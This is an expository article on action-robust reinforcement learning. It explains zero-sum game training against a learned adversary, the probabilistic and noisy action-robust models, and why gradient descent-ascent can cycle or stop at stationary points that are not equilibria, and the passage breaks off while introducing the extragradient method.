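# Mixed Nash equilibrium training for action-robust reinforcement learning, and why gradient methods stall

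## Training an agent against an adversary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program tends to work well under the conditions it was trained in but can fail badly in others. For example, a simulated robot that has learned to walk on carpet may fall over on ice. One way to address this is adversarial training, in which a second program interferes with the first while it learns its task. The second program gains whatever the first loses, so the first has to find behaviour that works despite the interference. The two programs are players in a game, and the natural goal of training is an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

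Equilibria of this kind are hard to reach because the usual gradient-based training methods can stop at points that are not equilibria. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed searching for a probability distribution over each player's policies instead of a single best policy. To find this distribution, they add random noise to every gradient step.

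### States, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, such as the angles and velocities of a walking robot's joints. The agent, which is the program being trained, takes an action a, such as applying forces at those joints. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a numerical reward r, for example for moving forward.

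The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards get less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away gets about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. A deterministic policy has one action for each state, while a stochastic policy has a probability distribution over actions and draws from it. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and training looks for the θ with the highest expected discounted return. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, recall that every ordinary Markov decision process of the kind they study has an optimal deterministic policy. A single agent therefore never needs to randomise to do its best, but an agent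 facing an opponent may need to.

Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Training reduces the difference between the critic's estimate at one step and the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. For a deterministic policy, an actor-critic method computes the gradient of Q with respect to the action, which gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the estimated return. It then uses the chain rule to update the policy network's parameters θ so that the network's action moves in that direction.

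### The game and its objective

A two-player zero-sum Markov game adds an adversary with its own policy, with parameters ω. At each step, both players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The next state and the reward depend on both actions. When the agent receives r, the adversary receives −r. The agent therefore tries to maximize J(θ, ω), its expected discounted return when the two policies act together, while the adversary tries to minimize it.

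The adversary needs some limit, or the agent has nothing to learn. One option is to set a perturbation strength α, which is the adversary's share of control. The adversary's action can either replace the agent's with probability α or be blended with it at every step, with weight α on the adversary's action.

The training objective is

max_θ min_ω J(θ, ω).

In the problem max_θ min_ω J(θ, ω), the agent chooses θ first and the adversary responds with the ω that minimizes the agent's return, so the agent's best choice is the θ with the highest worst-case return. In the reversed problem, min_ω max_θ J(θ, ω), the adversary chooses first and the agent responds. Moving second never hurts a player, so the first value can never exceed the second. For any θ and ω, the lowest return that an adversary can force on θ is at most J(θ, ω), which is at most the highest return that an agent can get against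 ω. Since this holds for every pair, it holds for the agent's best θ and the adversary's best ω. The gap between the two values is how much a player gains by knowing the opponent's choice in advance.

Matching pennies is the simplest game with such a gap. Each player lays down a coin. The agent wins one point if the coins match and loses one if they differ.

| Agent's payoff | Adversary shows heads | Adversary shows tails |
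|---|---|---|
| Agent shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Agent shows tails | −1 | +1 |

If the agent must commit to a side first, the adversary shows the other side, so max-min is −1. If the adversary must commit first, the agent copies it, so min-max is +1. In each of the four cells, the loser could win by turning over its coin, so none of the cells is stable.

If the players can randomise, with the agent showing heads with probability p and the adversary with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). This is zero at p = ½ whatever the adversary does, and zero at q = ½ whatever the agent does. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to show heads half the time, and the order of max and min no longer matters. A player that uses any other probability can be exploited. For example, an agent that shows heads 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 points a round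 to an adversary that always shows tails.

The general definitions follow the same pattern. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair (θ, ω) such that

J(θ′, ω) ≤ J(θ, ω) ≤ J(θ, ω′) for every θ′ and ω′.

The left inequality means that the agent cannot gain by changing only θ, and the right one means that the adversary cannot gain by changing only ω. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player draws its choice from a probability distribution, the payoff is the average over both draws, and neither player can gain by changing only its own distribution. The distributions in the training game are over parameters, and so over whole policies, instead of over the two sides of a coin as in matching pennies.

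*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the classical result that, in games with finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium exists and max-min equals min-max. This result requires stochastic policies. Tessler and colleagues note that a zero-sum game has a well-defined value over stochastic policies but not always over deterministic ones. A robot controlled by a deterministic neural network cannot randomize, like a player who has to pick heads or tails, and whether this puts it at a disadvantage depends on how the adversary interferes. In addition, J(θ, ω) is generally neither concave in the network parameters θ nor convex in ω, and Kamalaruban and colleagues warn that a pure equilibrium may not exist.

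### Gradient steps and exploitability

Gradient descent-ascent is the obvious way to train both players. Each follows the gradient of its own payoff with some step size η:

θ ← θ + η ∇_θ J(θ, ω)
ω ← ω − η ∇_ω J(θ, ω)

Simultaneous gradient steps fail to converge even in matching pennies. Suppose the agent plays heads with probability p and the adversary with probability q. With x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, the agent's expected payoff is xy. A step of size η changes x to x + ηy and y to y − ηx, which multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². The strategies therefore spiral slowly away from the equilibrium at p = q = 1/2 until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. With other payoffs, the updates can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

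Training therefore needs a measure of how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium, and J itself will not do, since a high return may only mean that the adversary is weak. Exploitability is the standard measure:

max_θ′ J(θ′, ω) − min_ω′ J(θ, ω′).

The duality gap is the amount the agent could gain by switching from its policy θ to its best response to the adversary's policy ω, plus the amount the adversary could gain by switching from ω to its best response to θ. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when θ and ω form an equilibrium. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, the gap is |x| + |y|, where x and y are each player's probability of showing heads minus their probability of showing tails. The gap is 0 when both players toss fair coins and 2 when each always shows the same side.

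With neural networks, nobody can compute the two best responses exactly, but an experimenter can approximate the adversary's by freezing the agent and training a fresh adversary against it. The frozen agent is then part of the environment, so training the adversary is an ordinary single-player problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), whose method trains one agent against a group of adversaries, reports returns with no disturbance, with random noise on the actions, and with an adversary trained to minimise the return of the policy under test. Agents trained against a single adversary coped fairly well with the noise but did worse than group-trained agents against the trained adversary, so random noise is a weak test. Even a trained adversary may miss the worst attack, so the agent's true worst-case return can be lower than the test suggests.

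### From robust control to deep learning

Treating error as an opponent is older than deep learning. Engineers design controllers using equations that only approximate the real machine. H∞ control, which emerged in the 1980s, represents the approximation errors as a disturbance acting on the system, and minimises the largest possible ratio of the size of the output errors to the size of the disturbance that caused them. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how to turn this into a game in which the controller minimises, and the disturbance maximises, the squared output error minus a multiple of the squared disturbance. The subtracted term penalises large disturbances. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) still uses the ratio form, training neural controllers on accumulated cost divided by accumulated squared disturbance.

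Morimoto and Doya brought the game into reinforcement learning in 2005 with a method that learns an actor, a disturber and a critic. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks. It builds on the idea that higher friction than expected has much the same effect as an extra force opposing the motion at the points of contact, so an agent that withstands all such forces should also withstand the change in friction. Listing every parameter that might differ between simulator and reality is impractical, as is sampling every possible force, so an adversary learns which forces harm the agent's performance.

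The agent trains for a number of iterations while the adversary's parameters stay fixed. The adversary then trains against the fixed agent, and the cycle repeats. If the adversary never changed, the agent could overfit to its particular attacks. Pinto and colleagues tested this alternating method on five simulated tasks (a pole balanced on a cart, a swimmer, and three robots that run, hop or walk). They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts and compared them with policies trained by the same learning algorithm without an adversary.

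The main finding was that adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward when the mass or friction was changed after training. They also did better against a freshly trained adversary. More surprisingly, their average reward over the 50 policies was higher on four of the five tasks even with no disturbance; the fifth, the pole, was too easy to separate the methods. The advantage was more modest when comparing only the best single policies. Adversarial training led by about 7 per cent on the running robot (5,444 against 5,093) and 8 per cent on the walker (5,854 against 5,418), tied on the pole, and was slightly behind on the swimmer and the hopper. Part of the benefit therefore seems to be that fewer training runs go wrong.

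None of this shows that the two players reached an equilibrium. Pinto and colleagues aimed for the equilibrium return but did not prove that alternation reaches it, and later work found that the training can go wrong. *Taming the Adversary* notes that the adversary can converge faster than the agent and then produce overly aggressive disturbances. Wu and colleagues saw this with a simulated walker. Under a standard adversary, the walker spent much of its training near collapse, with its torso low and its speed close to zero, where it could learn little about walking. Weakening the adversary in states that were already risky raised returns and reduced variation between runs, while strengthening it there made training unstable.

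Using a weaker adversary throughout does not solve this, because an agent learns nothing about robustness from perturbations that are too mild. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a narrow bridge. In open ground an agent can recover from heavy interference, but the same interference on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. A robust agent should learn to take another route if there is one, but if the bridge is the only route, the adversary has to leave the agent some chance of getting across.

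### What the adversary changes

Pinto and colleagues let their adversary push on chosen points of the robot's body. Other methods disrupt other parts of the loop between agent and environment. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a separate module for each part in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks. They complain that researchers usually design a robust policy for only one kind of disruption. It therefore matters which kind of disruption a result covers.

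An observation adversary falsifies the state the agent sees. The agent acts on the false state, but the environment changes according to the true one. For example, a car with a wrong GPS reading may steer into a wall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved that this is a different mathematical problem from the Markov game, in which both players see the true state. Against the strongest observation adversary, there may be no stationary policy that is best from every state, so a policy may have to accept a lower return from one state to get a higher return from another.

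Parameter perturbation changes physical properties such as the mass of a limb, the length of a torso or the friction of the floor. The agent sees the true state and its commands go through unaltered, but the same command has a different effect. In the worst-case version, an adversary picks the most harmful values within a set range. Dynamics randomisation is a common alternative without an adversary. It draws the values at random during training and, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes it, maximises expected performance over that distribution. The resulting policy can perform well on average but still fail on a few combinations of mass and friction.

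An action adversary alters the agent's command on its way to the environment, without changing the observation or the physics. Tessler and colleagues argue that this is more practical than worst-case training over physical parameters. That training needs a range of plausible parameter values, which is often hard to obtain, and deep-learning versions of it also need control over a simulator. Perturbing the action needs neither, and it can still represent some physical changes, since extra weight acts on a robot much like a force in the opposite direction.

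Kamalaruban and colleagues acknowledge that an action adversary can stand in only for changes in the dynamics that a change of action could imitate. An adversary that shares control of a walking robot's joint motors can mimic a sluggish motor, but it cannot push the torso from outside as a gust of wind would.

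## Two models of a perturbed action

Tessler and colleagues showed that replacing the agent's action with the adversary's leads to a different game from blending the two. The agent always has an optimal deterministic policy under replacement, but may have to randomise under blending.

The probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process, or PR-MDP, is the model with replacement. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, and π̄(a|s) the corresponding probability for the adversary. The environment then receives action a with probability

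(1 − α) π(a|s) + α π̄(a|s).

The noisy action-robust Markov decision process, or NR-MDP, is the model with blending. If the agent picks a and the adversary picks b, the environment receives the single action

(1 − α) a + α b.

Suppose a motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, the perturbation strength α is 0.1, the agent commands 1 and the adversary commands −1. In the PR-MDP, the motor receives 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. In the NR-MDP, it receives 0.8 every time. The average command is the same, but a robot that copes with a slightly weak motor may still fall over when the motor briefly runs backwards.

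Blending only makes sense if every point between two allowed actions is also allowed. This holds for motor torques but not for a choice between "left" and "right". Replacement works in both cases. In either model, a policy's robust value is its expected return against the worst-case adversary. At α = 0, the adversary has no influence and the task is an ordinary Markov decision process.

Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to a sudden push and the NR-MDP to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot. The second comparison is looser, because the extra weight stays the same while the adversary can change its action from state to state. *Taming the Adversary* makes a related objection to both models: letting the adversary perturb only the action limits its influence by construction, but is better suited to uncertainty about actions than to lasting disturbances to the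 dynamics.

A later variant, from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), adds a perturbation δ to the agent's action a instead of blending the two. The environment receives a + δ, where no component of δ may exceed a bound ε in size. The agent's action keeps its full strength, whereas in the NR-MDP with α = 0.1 it shrinks by a tenth even if the adversary's action is zero. However, a + δ can fall outside the range of sensible actions.

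### The link to uncertain dynamics

Both models are related to an older one, the robust Markov decision process. In that model, the designer specifies an uncertainty set of possible transition probabilities and rewards, and looks for the policy with the best return under the worst member of the set. In their conference talk, Tessler and colleagues called this model important but not feasible in practical applications.

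The PR-MDP is a special case of it. Write P(s′|s, a) for the probability of moving from state s to s′ after action a, and r(s, a) for the reward. If the agent picks a and the adversary picks b, the agent moves to s′ with probability

(1 − α) P(s′|s, a) + α P(s′|s, b)

and expects the reward (1 − α) r(s, a) + α r(s, b). An agent that does not know b faces exactly the same problem as one that does not know the dynamics. Each adversary policy corresponds to one member of the uncertainty set, and α alone fixes how far the members can stray from the original dynamics.

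The resulting set is also rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choices in other states. This keeps the optimal policy simple because the adversary in the PR-MDP takes control with probability α at every step, whatever happened before, so the agent needs to know only the current state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses a contrasting model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the agent must count how often the dynamics have already deviated from normal. An optimal agent in that model may act differently on two visits to the same state.

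### When a fixed action is enough

Tessler and colleagues proved that every PR-MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and that max-min equals min-max even if both players use only deterministic policies (their Proposition 1). The proof rests on a sum that splits in two. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the environment executes a in state s and both players then play optimally. The value of state s is

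max_a min_b [(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α Q(s, b)] = (1 − α) max_a Q(s, a) + α min_b Q(s, b).

The agent's choice affects only the first term and the adversary's only the second, so neither player's best action depends on what the other does, and the order of moves doesn't matter. Randomising also cannot help, because an average of Q values is never higher than the largest one.

The agent must still account for the adversary. In cliff walking, a standard grid task, each move loses 1 point, and stepping off the cliff loses 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge. If an adversary controls a fifth of the moves, each step along the edge carries an expected penalty of about 20 points, while a route one row further away takes only two extra moves. Q already includes the low future returns near the edge, so the action with the highest Q can lead away from the edge.

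In the NR-MDP, the corresponding quantity is Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb). Q is evaluated at a mixture of the two actions, so the value no longer splits into one term for a and another for b. A one-state game shows the consequence. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, α is one half, and the reward is the absolute value of the executed action, which is |a + b|/2 in the NR-MDP.

If the agent always plays the same action a, the adversary plays −a and the reward is 0. If the agent instead chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, then against any b it earns (1 + b)/2 half the time and (1 − b)/2 the other half, for an average of 1/2. No policy can guarantee more, because an adversary that plays 0 limits the reward to |a|/2, which is at most 1/2.

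In the PR-MDP with the same reward, the agent can play 1. It has control half the time and earns 1 when it does. In the other half, the worst the adversary can do is play 0.

| Agent's policy | Worst-case reward, NR-MDP | Worst-case reward, PR-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Coin flip between −1 and 1 | ½ | ½ |

Tessler and colleagues proved that an NR-MDP may have no optimal deterministic policy (Proposition 4), using an example whose reward is the square of the executed action. For α up to one half, the best fixed action guarantees (1 − 2α)², while the coin flip guarantees (1 − α)². At α = 0.1, the strength they later used in their experiments, these values are 0.64 and 0.81, so the best deterministic guarantee is about a fifth lower.

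Randomising helps in these games because the reward has a valley between two good actions. Similarly, if a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, an adversary that knows which side it will take can nudge it towards the middle. If the reward were concave in the action, and so had no valleys, the agent in a one-step game could replace any random choice with its average and do at least as well against every adversary. Randomising also requires the players to choose simultaneously, because an adversary that saw the chosen action would counter it every time.

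A deterministic neural network is therefore not a handicap in principle in the PR-MDP, but it can be in the NR-MDP. Even for the PR-MDP, Proposition 1 is about the set of all policies, so it doesn't cover a network too small to represent the best action in every state at once. And when a network can represent the optimal policy, training still has to find it.

### Solving the game by policy iteration

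If the dynamics are known and the number of states is finite, an algorithm can find the equilibrium of a PR-MDP by policy iteration. In its ordinary single-player form, policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policy and improving the policy against that value. Tessler and colleagues adapted it to two players by repeating two stages:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and compute the agent's best response with any solver for ordinary Markov decision processes.
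2. Compute the value of the two policies together. In each state, find the adversary action that minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

In the basic version, the adversary switches to these minimising actions completely. In the soft version, it moves only part of the way:

new adversary policy = (1 − η) × old policy + η × minimising policy,

where the step size η lies between 0 and 1. The soft version follows a gradient: among all valid policies, the minimising policy is the one that points most directly along the direction in which the agent's value falls. Moving a fraction of the way towards it is known as a Frank-Wolfe step, and it has the advantage that a mixture of two valid policies is always a valid policy. With η = 1 the soft version and the basic version are the same.

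Each iteration multiplies the largest error over all states, measured from the equilibrium value, by at most 1 − η + γη, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, the factor is 0.9, and 44 iterations are enough to cut the error to a hundredth of its starting size. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99, and the same reduction takes up to 459 iterations.

In the proof, the agent always plays a best response, so its value against the current adversary never falls below the equilibrium value. Each adversary update lowers this value or leaves it unchanged. The unchanged part of the adversary's policy, with weight 1 − η, does not increase the error, and the new part, with weight η, shrinks it by the factor γ. Each update therefore multiplies the error by at most 1 − η + γη.

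Tessler and colleagues expect the soft version to be less sensitive to errors in the computed values, which would make up for its slower pace, but they did not analyse this. They also warn that a small change in the adversary's policy can dramatically change the agent's best response.

To improve in the second stage, the adversary has to minimise the best one-step result that the agent could still obtain, which is a min-max problem. This is easy only in the PR-MDP, where the agent's part of the sum does not contain the adversary's action and can be ignored, leaving an ordinary minimisation. In the NR-MDP, the agent's part cannot be ignored, so the adversary still has to solve the min-max problem.

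In the absolute-value game, an adversary that minimises on its own never settles on an action. Suppose it starts at −1. The agent's best response is −1, which earns 1. The adversary then moves to 1, which would reduce the reward to 0, but the agent switches to 1 and earns 1 again. The adversary returns to −1, and the cycle repeats. The agent can earn (1 + |b|)/2 against any adversary action b, so an adversary that solves the min-max problem plays 0 and reaches the equilibrium value of one half at once.

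Policy iteration with this min-max step converges in the NR-MDP at rate γ, but every iteration must solve a small game over stochastic policies in each state. A single gradient computation is no longer enough to find the adversary's improvement.

### Learning the PR-MDP from experience

Policy iteration requires the transition probabilities and rewards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, asked how much experience an agent needs if it starts without knowing them. They studied a tabular PR-MDP with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their motivating examples include a failing robot actuator and a patient who forgets to take a prescribed drug.

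Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of Q for every state, action and time step. During an episode, it usually executes the action with the highest upper estimate, but with probability α it executes the action with the lowest lower estimate to simulate the adversary. After the episode, it updates its model of the environment and recomputes both estimates from the last step back to the first, using the split equation for the value of a state. It adds a margin to the upper estimates and subtracts one from the lower ones, and these margins shrink with more visits to a state and action.

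With high probability, the optimal robust value and the robust value of the current policy both lie between the two estimates. The gap between the estimates at the start of an episode is therefore a certificate that bounds how far the current policy is from optimal. The algorithm returns the policy with the smallest gap.

Liu and colleagues measure regret, the algorithm's total shortfall in robust value over K episodes compared with the optimal policy. They prove that for large K, regret grows at most in proportion to √(SAH³K), apart from logarithmic factors. The resulting bound on the average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. To get within a small error ε of the optimum, the algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes.

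These rates match known lower bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning, again up to logarithmic factors. Since an ordinary task is a PR-MDP with α = 0, no algorithm that covers every α can do better in general. Algorithms for general two-player Markov games can also solve the PR-MDP, but their guarantees are worse by a factor of A or of H². In a general game where each player has A actions, the outcome depends on both players' choices, so there are A² combinations to learn about, whereas in a PR-MDP the environment executes only one player's action at each step.

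Liu and colleagues also analysed a simpler algorithm that updates its estimates without building a model of the environment. Its regret bound is √(SAH⁵K), which is larger by a factor of H.

The model-based algorithm was trained with α = 0.2 and tested on cliff walking and on an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart. During testing, either a random action or a fixed harmful one sometimes replaced the agent's choice. The harmful action was a step towards the cliff in the first task and a push of 0.5 newtons to the left in the second. Averaged over 100 runs, the algorithm generally earned much more reward than a similar algorithm trained without an adversary. It also converged faster than an earlier robust method that had no guarantee on the amount of experience needed. However, a push that always goes left is a mild disturbance, and the certificates provide more information about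 the worst case than these tests do.

### Gradients for neural networks

Tables do not scale to a walking robot, whose joint angles and velocities vary continuously. For such tasks, Tessler and colleagues extended deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm that trains a deterministic policy on stored past transitions. Their version has one network μ_θ for the agent, another μ̄_ω for the adversary, and a single critic that estimates Q for the two policies acting together. The gradients are

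∇_θ J = (1 − α) E[∇_θ μ_θ(s) ∇_a Q(s, a)]
∇_ω J = α E[∇_ω μ̄_ω(s) ∇_b Q(s, b)],

where E is an average over the states that the two players visit.

The factors 1 − α and α are the agent's and the adversary's shares of control. At α = 0.1, the agent's gradient has nine times the weight of the adversary's, which has much the same effect as giving the agent a larger step size.

In the PR-MDP, the algorithm evaluates the slope of Q at each player's own action. Each player then acts as if it fully controlled the current step, and the opponent affects that slope only through the later rewards included in Q. In the NR-MDP, the algorithm evaluates the slope for both players at the blended action, which they push in opposite directions.

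The critic's training target is the reward plus a discounted next-step value that depends on the model. In the PR-MDP, this value is the average of Q at the two players' next actions, with weights 1 − α and α. In the NR-MDP, it is Q at the next blended action.

The convergence proof does not apply to this algorithm, which Tessler and colleagues describe as a heuristic. The agent takes a fixed number of gradient steps between adversary steps instead of computing a full best response, and the critic is approximate. In the NR-MDP, the restriction to deterministic networks can also rule out the best policy, and the adversary's update does not solve the min-max problem.

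### Experiments on simulated robots

They tested it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for robot control tasks. They first tuned the method on a one-legged hopping robot, trying five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 and between 2 and 20 agent updates per adversary update. They also compared exploration with no added noise, noise on the actions, and noise on the network's parameters. They trained each configuration from five random seeds, then ran each final policy for 100 episodes with no adversary but with body masses not used in training. The baseline was ordinary DDPG with parameter noise, the strongest non-robust variant.

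PR-MDP training behaved predictably, performing best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse on either side. NR-MDP training was often competitive, but small changes in settings could alter its results radically, with no clear pattern. For the remaining tasks, Tessler and colleagues fixed α at 0.1 in both models. They used ten agent updates per adversary update and parameter noise for the PR-MDP, and one agent update per adversary update and action noise for the NR-MDP.

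They then applied these settings to other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. One test replaced the chosen action with a random one at varying probabilities, and another changed the robot's mass. On most tasks, agents from both models beat the baseline. PR-MDP training did better than NR-MDP on the hopping robot, but not on every task.

More surprisingly, the robust agents also tended to get higher rewards when nothing disturbed them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that action-robust training acts as implicit regularisation, steering learning towards policies that generalise better. Exploration probably also contributes. On the hopping robot, PR-MDP training beat the baseline even without added exploration noise, because the adversary's interventions exposed the agent to unfamiliar situations.

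A follow-up experiment separated the two effects by having the agent collect data alone and using the adversary only in the gradient and critic updates. NR-MDP training kept most of its advantage, which therefore seems to come from the altered objective. PR-MDP training lost its advantage and needed the adversary to act during data collection as well. One possible reason is that the PR-MDP critic must estimate the value of the adversary's actions, which may be far from anything the agent would do, and it cannot learn their effects if they are never executed. In the NR-MDP, with α = 0.1, the blended action stays close to the agent's own.

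On the inverted pendulum, PR-MDP training did worse than the non-robust baseline. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations: they had tuned the settings on a different robot, and a strong adversary may make it impossible to keep the pole upright. Liu and colleagues' algorithm later learned to balance a pendulum with α = 0.2, which casts some doubt on the second explanation. However, they used a different learning method, so the comparison is not conclusive.

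Evidence from outside the original paper is less favourable. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduces a competing method, includes PR-MDP training in some of its experiments and describes it as "lacking in robustness". The original tests also don't show how close the agents came to an equilibrium, because they used random actions and altered masses instead of a trained adversary.

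The last experiment bears more directly on that question. Tessler and colleagues reversed the training ratio, so that the adversary took many gradient steps for each step of the agent. In theory, the order of max and min makes no difference in the PR-MDP, so both schedules should produce equally good agents, but the agents trained against the stronger adversary did worse. This may be entirely because the agent received fewer updates for the same total number of steps. The other possibility they raise is that a faster adversary drives training more quickly to a solution that is poor for the agent.

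## Where gradient descent-ascent stops

Gradient descent-ascent has four possible outcomes. It can reach a global equilibrium, where neither player gains from any change to its own parameters. It can reach a local saddle point, where neither player gains from a small change but one might gain from a large change. It can stop at a non-equilibrium stationary point, where both gradients are zero although at least one player could do better by moving a little. It can also cycle indefinitely.

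| Outcome | Would a small change help either player? | Would a large change help? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global equilibrium | No | No | Two fair coins in matching pennies |
| Local saddle point | No | Possibly | Opposite extreme actions in the squared-reward game |
| Non-equilibrium stationary point | Yes, although both gradients are zero | Yes | The curve θω = 0.5 in the polynomial game |
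| Cycle | Yes, at almost every moment | Yes | Small starting values in the polynomial game |

The squared-reward game is the NR-MDP of Tessler and colleagues in which a coin flip beats every fixed action. With α = 0.1, its reward is (0.9a + 0.1b)², where the agent's action a and the adversary's action b lie between −1 and 1. From almost any start, gradient steps push the players to a = 1 and b = −1, or to the mirror image, where the reward is 0.64. At a = 1 and b = −1, slightly decreasing the agent's action lowers the reward, and slightly increasing the adversary's action raises it. Neither player gains from a small move, so this is a local saddle point. But the agent could jump to a = −1 and earn 1, so the exploitability is 0.36. The game has no pure equilibrium.

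It is harder to explain why training stops at stationary points that are not equilibria, because a single learner almost never does. The gradient is zero at a local minimum as well as at a local maximum, but a learner using gradient ascent will leave the minimum after the slightest disturbance. With two players, the opponent's steps can push the first player back to the minimum faster than it moves away.

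The terminology in this field can be misleading because papers use different terms for the points where gradient methods stop. Kamalaruban and colleagues call a method "trapped" when it stops at a non-equilibrium stationary point. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, use "local min-max" for a local saddle point and "critical point" for any point where both gradients vanish. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, use "local Nash equilibrium" for any point where no player can improve its payoff to first order with a small permitted move. Their definition includes points where a player is at a local minimum of its own payoff, which Kamalaruban and colleagues would call traps.

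### A polynomial with a curve of traps

Kamalaruban and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game in which each player controls one number:

f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω.

The agent chooses θ to maximise f, and the adversary chooses ω to minimise it. Both numbers lie between −2 and 2. The gradients are

∂f/∂θ = ω(2θω − 1)
∂f/∂ω = θ(2θω − 1).

Both vanish at (0, 0), where f = 0, and everywhere on the curve θω = 0.5, where f = −0.25.

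The point (0, 0) is a weak global equilibrium. When ω = 0, the agent cannot change the payoff from 0, and when θ = 0, neither can the adversary. No other pair is a pure equilibrium.

The payoff, p² − p, depends only on the product p = θω and has its minimum, −0.25, at p = 0.5. Every point on the curve therefore gives the adversary its best possible result and the agent its worst. The agent's gradient is zero at these points, but they are not local saddle points, because any change in θ, up or down, would raise the agent's payoff.

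To see where training leads, suppose that the steps are so small that θ and ω move continuously:

dθ/dt = ω(2θω − 1)
dω/dt = −θ(2θω − 1).

If we multiply the first line by θ and the second by ω, then add them, the right-hand sides cancel, so θ² + ω² never changes. The players therefore stay on their starting circle around the origin. They move anticlockwise where θω is below 0.5 and clockwise where it is above.

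Whether the players stop depends on the size of the circle. On the circle θ² + ω² = r², θω is at most r²/2. If r² is below 1, the circle never meets the curve θω = 0.5, and the players go round the equilibrium forever. If r² is above 1, the circle crosses the curve, and the players come to rest at a crossing where |θ| is larger than |ω|. For example, players starting at (1, 1), where r² = 2, move clockwise and approach (1.366, 0.366). The agent's payoff falls from 0 to −0.25. If the adversary then kept ω fixed, the agent could raise its payoff to 1.27 by jumping to θ = −2, so the exploitability is about 1.52.

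Theorem 1 of Kamalaruban and colleagues states that if θω starts above 0.5, the continuous-time dynamics converge to a non-equilibrium stationary point on the curve. This is correct, since θω > 0.5 implies r² > 1. However, the published proof wrongly describes the players as moving around the circle at a constant speed, when their speed falls to zero as they approach the curve. The theorem still holds because it depends only on the fixed radius and the directions of motion.

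More starting points end on the curve than the theorem covers. Of starting points drawn uniformly from the square [−2, 2]², about 31 per cent satisfy θω > 0.5, but about 80 per cent have r² > 1 and end on the curve. For example, a start at (1.5, 0) ends there even though θω = 0.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also summarise the continuous-time dynamics as either getting trapped or converging to the equilibrium, depending on the start. The claim about convergence is wrong. The distance from the origin never changes, so no path can reach the origin unless it starts there. The remaining 20 per cent of starts produce cycles.

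Their other example reverses the signs, so that f(θ, ω) = θω − θ²ω². The curve θω = 0.5 now gives the highest payoff, 0.25, so the adversary is stuck at its worst point. Training that starts at (1, 1) ends at (0.366, 1.366). With θ fixed at 0.366, a new adversary could play ω = −2 and reduce the payoff to about −1.27. This may be the more dangerous failure for robust training, because the return during training is high and doesn't show that the adversary has stopped lowering it.

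### Finite steps and extragradient

Real algorithms take steps of finite size. If both players update simultaneously with step size η, each update multiplies r² = θ² + ω² by 1 + η²(2θω − 1)², so the circles become outward spirals. A run that starts near the equilibrium drifts away until r² exceeds 1, then settles on the curve. With η = 0.1 and a start at distance 0.1 from the origin, this takes roughly 500 steps. With small simultaneous steps, practically every run therefore ends on the curve.

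In their experiments, Kamalaruban and colleagues update the players in turn, so the adversary responds to the agent's new θ. Near the origin, where f is close to −θω, this removes the outward drift but adds no inward drift, so the players keep circling.

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich developed in 1976, does produce an inward drift. Each update has two stages:

1. Both players take an ordinary gradient step to a trial point.
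2. They return to where they were and take the real step, using the gradients measured at the trial point.

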